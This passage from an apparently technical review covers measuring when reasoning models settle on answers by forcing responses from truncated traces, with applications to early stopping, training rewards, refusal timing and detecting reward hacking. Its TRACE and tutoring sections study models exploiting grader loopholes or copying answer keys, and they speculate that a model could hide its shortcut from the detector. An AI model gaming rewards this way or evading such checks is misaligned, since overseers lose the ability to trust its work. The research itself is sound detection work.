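*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* defines the last change as follows. If A_0 is the answer without thinking and A_i the answer after i sentences, it occurs right after sentence

t* = max{ i : A_i ≠ A_{i+1} }.

One odd answer near the end is enough to move t* to that point. The study therefore also uses a smoothed version, in which a new answer counts only after it has lasted several sentences in a row. For Qwen3-4B on numeric problems, smoothing cut the average number of changes per trace from 7.2 to 1.6, so most changes were brief.

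| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changes | Never changes, smoothed | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 856 |

The headline figure of 32% depends heavily on this mix. The answer changed in about three quarters of the numeric problems, but almost never when the model only had to choose a tool. A set of mathematics problems would give a very different impression of how often thinking matters.

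The token counts also seem to cover only traces in which the answer changed. On the tool task they amount to 57% of the thinking, but this would be close to 100% if the many traces that never changed were included. If so, the tool task's figure of 856 tokens comes from about a dozen of 1,000 traces. It still appears to get the same weight as each of the other three tasks' figures in the overall figure of 760, which is close to the plain average of the last column. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of the thinking came after the answer last changed.

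Lorup forced an answer only every 2,048 tokens. An answer may have settled up to 2,048 tokens before the cut that first shows it, so Lorup argues that the measured share after the settling point is too small. Traces shorter than 3,072 tokens also had no cuts and counted as unsettled until the end. But wide spacing can miss an answer that changes and changes back between two cuts, which makes the answer appear to settle earlier than it would with a cut after every sentence. The sentence-level results suggest that such changes are common, so the measured share of 54–64% isn't necessarily a lower limit.

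### Settled answers that are wrong

Half of the Qwen3.5-9B traces in Lorup's study had settled on their final answer within the first 36% of the thinking. This was nearly as true of the wrong answers as of the correct ones:

| How the trace ended | Thinking after the answer settled, hard problems | Thinking after the answer settled, broader set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 65% | 67% |
| Wrong answer | 59% | 59% |
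| Reached the token limit | 36% | 53% |

In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the model typically spent more than half of its tokens without changing the mistake. A long run of identical forced answers doesn't show that the answer is correct or even final, as with the placeholder 0 in Mo and colleagues' example, so it is hard to build a stopping rule on these findings.

The model's own text is little help in finding the settling point, because explicit statements of the answer came long after the forced answers had stopped changing. Lorup searched the traces for statements such as "the answer is" and took the first one that no later statement contradicted. Only 5–11% of the thinking came after it. These statements were reliable, since 93–100% of the forced answers after them matched the final answer.

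Wang, McInerney and colleagues sampled 128 answers after every paragraph and could distinguish three stages, in which the model was almost never right, then sometimes right by chance, then always right. The number of different answers among the 128 usually fell to one as accuracy levelled off. A single forced answer can be correct in the middle stage, so one correct answer doesn't show that the model can reliably stop there. They drew only one trace per question, so their curves don't show how much the timing varies between attempts.

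Carlon and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts a forced answer only if it is correct and stays correct at every later check, up to 512 tokens. This excludes lucky answers and stable mistakes. They call it "retrospective stable correctness" because a researcher can calculate it only after collecting the later answers.

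## Using the measurement to stop, train and check models

Researchers plot accuracy curves using complete traces and, usually, an answer key. A system that stops a model early to save tokens must decide when to stop without either. At token 2,000, for example, it doesn't have the text the model would have written by token 8,000.

### Stopping when forced answers agree

The simplest stopping rule waits for the forced answer to stop changing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, closed the thinking after every sentence, forced an answer with greedy decoding, and ended the trace once a fixed number of successive answers were the same. The rule needs no answer key and no training. These are their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

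| Questions | Accuracy, complete traces | Accuracy, stopping on agreement | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

NaturalQuestions contains factual questions that need little reasoning, and the rule improved accuracy there. On the competition problems it stopped far too early.

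Liu and Wang also measured how far through each trace the answer stopped changing for good. On MATH-500 this most often happened about 80% of the way through, so a rule that saves 75% of the tokens must usually stop well before then. While the trace is running, the rule can detect only that the answer has stayed the same for a few sentences.

### Replaying 3,520 rules on the same traces

A stricter version of the rule might still be safe. To find out, Mo and colleagues generated and stored one trace per problem for each random seed, then forced answers from copies of its prefixes. They could then test any rule on the stored traces without changing the reasoning. A rule's answer is the short forced answer at the point where the rule stops the trace, and every forced answer counts towards the rule's token total.

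Each rule stops the reasoning if a large enough share of the last W forced answers agree. Mo and colleagues varied W from 1 to 30 and the required share from 60% to 100%. They also varied how often to force an answer, how many tokens must pass before a stop, and whether to ignore doubtful answers, such as single letters. These combinations gave 3,520 rules.

They fixed three sets of limits in advance, and a rule had to meet every condition in at least one set:

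| Limits | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest saving | Share of test settings where the rule must save tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

The test settings were the 18 combinations of two models, three sets of competition problems and three random seeds. Mo and colleagues applied the three limits to a development split containing a fifth of the problems, and no rule met any of them. Only 40 rules lost 1.0 point of accuracy or less, and they saved at most 0.2% of the tokens, or 2.07% if the tokens used for forced answers aren't counted. Saving 10% of the tokens lowered accuracy by at least 2.66 points, and saving 30% lowered it by at least 11.8.

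CertaIndex at its default setting, which stops after three matching answers without hedging words, lost 56 to 70 points on these traces. Koh and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only about three points under the similar DynaSoR rule, but they let it write a full answer after the stop, so it could redo much of the missing reasoning. In the CertaIndex test, Mo and colleagues submitted the short forced answer itself, forced answers more often and used smaller models.

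### Corrections that an early stop prevents

To see what the rules got wrong, Mo and colleagues ran one rule for each window size on all 3,420 traces from the two models. Each rule forced an answer every 128 tokens and required all the answers in the window to agree.

| Answers that must agree | Stops on an answer the trace later abandoned | Tokens saved | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained |
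|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% | 1,751 | 41 |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% | 879 | 47 |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% | 155 | 57 |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% | 42 | 40 |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% | 30 | 39 |

The last two columns count a trace that reached its token limit as wrong, so any correct answer forced from it counts as a gain. Among the traces that finished, the rule with a window of 12 stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have replaced. The model would have corrected a mistake in 155 of those cases, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in only 16.

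This imbalance is partly due to the models' accuracy. Finished traces ended with the correct answer 93.3% of the time, so when a model changes its answer after the stopping point, it usually changes to the right one. Mo and colleagues make this point and base their argument on the number of lost corrections rather than the ratio. The same arithmetic suggests that agreement is most harmful on problems a model can solve but hasn't solved yet. If the model was never going to find the answer, stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy.

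Requiring more agreement helps only by delaying the stop. A placeholder answer can also repeat for longer than almost any agreement window. One model answered 0 at 27 successive cuts. Most of the early agreement was wrong. In half of the development-split cases where three successive forced answers ever agreed, they first did so within the first tenth of the trace. The answer at first agreement was correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for complete traces.

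### How much the failed search shows

The main result, that none of the 3,520 rules passed, depends partly on how Mo and colleagues averaged the scores. They gave all 18 test settings equal weight, although the development split had only six AIME problems for each model and seed. One extra mistake on one of those problems lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, nearly all the loss the conservative limits allow. When they weighted every problem equally, 634 rules lost 1.0 point or less, and the best of them saved 9.13%, just short of the required 10%.

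The results also differed between splits. On the training split, 478 rules met the conservative limits, and 364 of those also met them on the test split. Their median loss was 0.6 points on the test split and 4.5 on the development split, which Mo and colleagues attribute mainly to two of the smallest settings. A good agreement rule may therefore exist for some mixes of problems, but it would probably save only about 10%.

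Mo and colleagues limit their conclusion to agreement used alone, with answers forced by one stop message, on competition mathematics. They didn't try other wordings of that message or test code, open-ended questions or agentic tasks. All 3,520 rules compare single answers from successive prefixes, so none takes a majority vote at one prefix. Unlike a single answer, a vote would show whether the model gives its leading answer nine times in ten or four times in ten.

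### Stopping on confidence

DEER measures something close to this without repeated sampling. As Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, describe it, the rule watches for words such as "Wait", which often mark a new line of thought. At each one, it replaces the word with a prompt for a final answer and records how probable the model finds each token of that trial answer. The confidence is the average

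C = (1/n) Σ max p(a_i),

where n is the number of tokens in the trial answer and max p(a_i) is the probability of the most likely token at position i. If C exceeds a threshold, the model stops thinking and answers. Otherwise DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues from where it was. For example, a trial answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98 has a confidence of 0.98. With probabilities 0.99, 0.60 and 0.90 the confidence is only 0.83, even if the same answer has appeared at the last five checks.

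On four sets of mathematics and science questions, Yang and colleagues found that DEER shortened the output of four distilled DeepSeek models by 30–43% on average and raised their accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. A token limit may explain part of the gain in accuracy. Without DEER, their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 5,818 tokens on the 2024 AIME, whereas Lin and colleagues measured about 13,500 for the same model. If a limit cut off many of the runs without DEER, stopping early would raise accuracy by letting the model give an answer before reaching the limit.

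Mo and colleagues ran DEER on their own stored traces, submitting the trial answer and including its tokens in the count. It met all three sets of limits. With a threshold of 0.995, it lost 0.33 points and saved 28.2%. It also met the conservative limits on the test split and on two further models. But the results depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.95, the setting Koh and colleagues used, DEER lost 5.87 points and saved 34.8%.

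DEER differs from the agreement rules both in what it measures and in where it checks. Mo and colleagues varied these separately and recorded the largest saving that cost no more than 1.0 point:

| | Checks at regular intervals | Checks at changes in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Checking at changes in the reasoning saved more tokens than checking at regular intervals. This was only partly because it forces fewer answers, since most of the gain remained when Mo and colleagues ignored the tokens spent on forced answers. But it didn't make stopping on agreement safer. To save 10% of the tokens, the best agreement rule lost 2.7 points with checks at regular intervals and 3.8 with checks at changes in the reasoning. Stopping on confidence lost nothing in either case, probably because a model can repeat a placeholder without giving it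 a high probability.

### Learning to stop from complete traces

Agreement is more useful when the whole trace is available. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) used agreement to label complete traces, then trained a model to detect when to stop.

They sampled 1,000 traces from Qwen3-4B on 50 mathematics problems and forced a short answer at up to 40 points in each. Let a_k be the answer forced at point k of K, a_T the answer forced at the end of the trace, and E(a, b) equal 1 if a and b are mathematically equivalent and 0 otherwise. The label at point j is

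y_j = E(a_j, a_T) · E(a_{j+1}, a_T) · … · E(a_K, a_T).

A point in a trace gets the label 1, meaning "stop", only if the forced answer there and every later one match the answer at the end. In one trace, the forced answer reached the correct 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106 and then returned to 107, so the "stop" labels begin only at 1,573 tokens.

The labeling doesn't use an answer key, so a trace that settles on a wrong answer also gets "stop" labels. Brown and colleagues consider this desirable because the rest of such a trace uses tokens without correcting the answer.

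Training raises the probability of the end-of-thinking marker at points labelled "stop" and lowers it at the others. A penalty keeps the model's predictions everywhere else close to the original ones. Without the penalty, accuracy fell to 0.03%, because the model repeated the marker or never gave an answer. The trained model ends its thinking sooner and needs no forced answers when it runs.

On MATH-500, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Settle cut the average output by 39.9%, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904. Brown and colleagues forced an answer from any run that reached the limit, and with those answers included, accuracy fell from 95.23% to 94.73%. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.27 to +0.27 points. The original model did much worse with a limit of 4,096 tokens, scoring 87.70% with an average of 3,115 tokens. Settle's improvement over DEER was smaller. Without forced answers, DEER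 scored 94.81% with 3,153 tokens and Settle scored 94.38% with 2,904.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the trained model recognises stable answers or has just learned to stop sooner. They paired prefixes of the same length that already gave the correct answer, where the answer would last in only one of the two, and compared the probability of the end-of-thinking marker. The prefix with the lasting answer had the higher probability in about 70% of pairs after training, compared with 50%, the same as chance, before training. So an unfinished trace contains some evidence that a correct answer will last, but far from enough to be sure.

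These results are compatible with those of Mo and colleagues, because answers that match all the way to the end of a trace make a good training label even though a run of matching answers is weak evidence about what comes next. Settle also does poorly on some of the same problems. With the stopping settings unchanged, it lost 2.6 points on AMC23, one of the competition sets that Mo and colleagues used, and 3.7 on the Minerva science and mathematics problems. It gained 3.8 points on OlympiadBench and lost less than one on GSM8K.

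Generating fewer tokens doesn't always save much time. When Brown and colleagues ran 100 problems one at a time, the median time per problem fell from 13.25 to 7.66 seconds. In batches of 32, the total time fell only from 324 to 302 seconds, and DEER took 521 seconds because of its trial answers.

### Rewarding each episode for its progress

Forced answers can also become part of a model's training reward. Qu and colleagues proposed this after their case study suggested that rewarding only the final answer teaches a model to think for longer without getting closer to the solution. Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a bonus for progress, which they define as

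r_prg(z_j; c) = J_r(μ(·|z_j, c)) − J_r(μ(·|c)).

Here c is the question and the trace so far, z_j is the next episode, and μ is the model answering after the "time is up" stop message. As before, J_r is the probability that the answer is correct, so progress is how much one episode changes mean forced accuracy.

If 5 of 20 forced answers are correct before an episode and 10 of 20 after it, accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and the episode's reward is +0.25. If the next episode lowers accuracy to 0.40, its reward is −0.10. With 20 answers at each cut, the standard error of the first reward is about 0.15, so a single reward is quite noisy.

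Over a complete trace, the intermediate values cancel:

(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_k − p_{k−1}) = p_k − p_0,

where p_j is the forced accuracy after j episodes. A model therefore can't raise its total by splitting the same thinking into more episodes, or by hiding an answer in one episode and revealing it in the next. What the bonus changes is which episodes get the credit.

Qu and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, they force 20 answers from each prefix, pick the prefix with the greatest total progress, and fine-tune the model on it if the answer that follows is correct. The intermediate values cancel when progress is summed, so this is the prefix with the highest forced accuracy. Luck therefore affects the choice, just as it affects the best cut in Step-wise Truncation Probing.

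The second version uses reinforcement learning. It stops a trace after a random number of episodes and samples several completions, half of which continue thinking while the rest answer immediately. Comparing rewards within this group supplies the progress bonus indirectly. Qu and colleagues tested this version on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling 20 ordinary answers per problem. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, which here rewards only the final answer.

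| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | None | 42.8% | 36.7% | 83.0% | 54.5% |
| | GRPO | 44.5% | 39.3% | 81.5% | 55.0% |
| | Penalty for length | 40.3% | 30.3% | 77.3% | 50.8% |
| | MRT | 47.2% | 39.7% | 83.1% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 28.7% | 26.0% | 69.9% | 44.9% |
| | GRPO | 29.8% | 27.3% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
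| | MRT | 30.3% | 29.3% | 72.9% | 47.1% |

The other two sets, MATH-500 and Minerva, showed almost no difference between GRPO and MRT.

Qu and colleagues describe MRT's improvement as two to three times GRPO's. This is correct for the averages, where MRT gained 1.4 and 2.2 points and GRPO gained 0.5 and 1.1, but the methods differ by only about one point. They call the gain statistically significant but report these scores without confidence intervals, and scores on sets as small as the AIME can easily change by a point between samples. Both methods start from models that already had extensive training, so large gains were unlikely.

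The token savings are more impressive. With voting over complete runs, the smaller distilled model matched its earlier accuracy on the 2024 AIME using about a fifth as many tokens after MRT. MRT was 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as GRPO. But it uses more compute during training, and Qu and colleagues leave a comparison at equal total compute to future work.

### What a model could learn from the stop message

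In this method, the stop message is part of the reward because the bonus depends on what the model answers after it. A model could raise its forced accuracy by reasoning better, but also in less useful ways.

The model could learn to write a provisional answer at the end of every episode. Garcia's experiments showed that small models readily copy a stated answer, so a line such as "so it's probably 12" might raise forced accuracy without improving the reasoning. The model could also learn to solve more of the problem after the stop message. The reinforcement learning version rewards the immediate answers directly, so if the answer phase is long enough, the model may move some of its reasoning there. Or it could get better at responding to one particular stop sentence without improving when a user stops it in another way.

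None of these would necessarily be bad. Someone who often interrupts a model might want it to keep a provisional answer ready. But they would all change what the accuracy curve means. Qu and colleagues report lower regret for MRT-trained models than for the others, but they calculate regret from the same kind of forced accuracy that the training rewards. The scores in the table are better evidence because they come from ordinary runs with no forced stop.

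A researcher could test for these effects by measuring the trained model's curve with an unfamiliar stop message and a tight limit on the answer. If the improvement disappears, the model has mainly learned to handle the original message. Qu and colleagues leave open whether their choice of μ is the best.

### Finding shortcuts with the area under the curve

A rise in accuracy very early in the trace can also be a sign of reward hacking, in which a model in training earns the reward without doing the task. The written reasoning may look normal even when this happens. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed TRACE to detect such cases by measuring how early in a trace the model can already earn its reward.

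TRACE cuts the reasoning at several fractions of its length, forces answers at each cut and calculates the average reward. For mathematics it uses five answers at a temperature of 0.7. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction kept. In this invented example, the cuts come at every quarter of the trace:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
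| Reward, solving the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| Reward, using a shortcut | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.975 |

The curve has to use the training reward, including any flaws in it, instead of true accuracy. For example, if a faulty grader accepts every negative number, a model that answers −48 at every cut has found the shortcut, even though −48 is wrong.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues built such loopholes on purpose. In one mathematics setting, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative answer. For programming, they put a solution in the prompt or accepted any program containing the word "else". They trained Qwen2.5 models with and without the loopholes, then labelled a response as hacking if it earned the reward with the loophole but failed when the loophole was removed or the hint was wrong.

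TRACE flags a response when its score exceeds the model's average score before training. The baseline was a larger language model that read the complete reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. When a single 3-billion-parameter model answered questions with and without a hint, TRACE approached an F1 of 1.0 on mathematics, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

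The method also worked when only some of the training questions contained a loophole. With hints in about a quarter of them, the TRACE score rose above 0.8. The scores then separated into two clusters, and a language model that compared the questions in each cluster identified the problem number as the loophole.

These loopholes were simple and artificial, and a high score doesn't always mean the model used one. Even without a shortcut, many traces reach their answer early and continue for thousands of tokens. Guessing on multiple-choice questions can produce the same pattern. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest recalibrating the threshold on questions known to have no loophole, which would also help if the original model was already using hints. TRACE can't score a response with no reasoning at all, and one of their small programming models learned to skip reasoning.

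The researchers expect that penalising high scores during training would backfire, because the model would learn to produce the shortcut answer only after its complete trace. They didn't test this.

### Replaying the prefix without the answer key

A shortcut in the prompt is still there when the researcher forces an answer, so the model can copy the answer from it whatever its reasoning contains. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters.

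Shen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to explain 1,000 GSM8K problems as a tutor would. In one condition, the prompt also contained the correct answer in a private note for the teacher. At each point where they cut an explanation off, they forced one answer of at most 8 tokens, first with the note in the prompt and then, using the same explanations, without it.

| Prompt when writing the explanation | Prompt when forcing the answer | Correct with no explanation | Correct after 10% | Correct after 100% |
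|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Question only | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% |
| Question and answer key | Question and answer key | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Question and answer key | Question only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% |

With the key in the prompt, the model gave the correct answer to 998 of the 1,000 problems before writing any explanation. The median area under the curve was 0.900, the highest possible with a first cut at 10%. Without the key, the median fell to 0.375, the same as for explanations written from the question alone. So the early answers came from the prompt, and the first part of the explanation contained almost no extra evidence of the answer.

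The key still influenced what the model wrote. Complete explanations written with it led to more correct answers, probably because the key helped the model avoid or repair mistakes. When Shen and colleagues tried a key that was off by one, the accuracy of the tutor's ordinary responses fell from 78.2% to 61.3%, and 272 of the 387 incorrect responses ended with the number in the false key.

Three tests are therefore necessary. Forcing answers with the key in the prompt shows whether the model has access to the answer. Replaying the prefixes without the key shows whether the written reasoning contains the answer. Changing the key shows whether the model relies on it.

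This limits what we can conclude from a high TRACE score, but doesn't invalidate the method. The disguised problem number helped only models that had learned in training to use it, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared these with models that hadn't, using the same prompts. If the prompt openly labels the answer, as in the tutoring study, even a model that would normally solve the problem can copy the answer when forced to respond early. A high score is then poor evidence that the model took the shortcut in its original response.

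The tutoring study used one small model, easy problems and a single deterministic answer per cut. Removing the key also leaves the model with an explanation it might not have written from the question alone, so the replay measures the information in the text, not the model's original state.

### Applying the measurement to refusals

The same procedure can measure decisions that don't involve calculating an answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used it in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* to study when reasoning models decide to refuse a request. They tested four open-weight models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

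For each request they sampled eight traces and kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each. They then sampled eight final responses from every prefix and used four classifiers to decide which were refusals. If q is the share of refusals from a prefix, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q).

It is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight fair coin flips would give 0.875 on average. For all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. For example, the average would be 0.2 if the responses split seven to one on 46% of the prefixes and were unanimous on the rest.

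Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the decision. The measure alone doesn't establish this if, as their description implies, the responses came directly after the cut. A model might refuse all eight times after 20% of the trace and comply all eight times after 60%, so disagreement would be zero at both cuts even though the decision had reversed. Detecting such reversals requires comparing the refusal rates at different cuts of the same trace.

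Ri and colleagues made that comparison in a second experiment on 500 requests. They looked for places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 final responses just before and just after each switch. Only 15–34% of the traces contained a switch. Depending on the model, 71–92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. In about three quarters of the cases, at least 95% of the responses already agreed before the switch.

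Thinking did affect some decisions to comply or refuse. Ri and colleagues compared the majority decision across 32 responses with thinking and 32 without it, and the two differed on up to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Some of those differences may be noise, since two sets of 32 responses from the same setting can also have different majorities when the model refuses about half the time. The changes didn't make any model better overall. When they could think, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

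Ri and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's activations at the first token of the trace. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time. This agrees with the early forced responses and with Boppana and colleagues' results on questions that mostly call for recall. But many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so a model doesn't need to deliberate about them. The prefixes that still give mixed responses are the ones where further thinking could matter, and we can learn little about them from an average over all requests.
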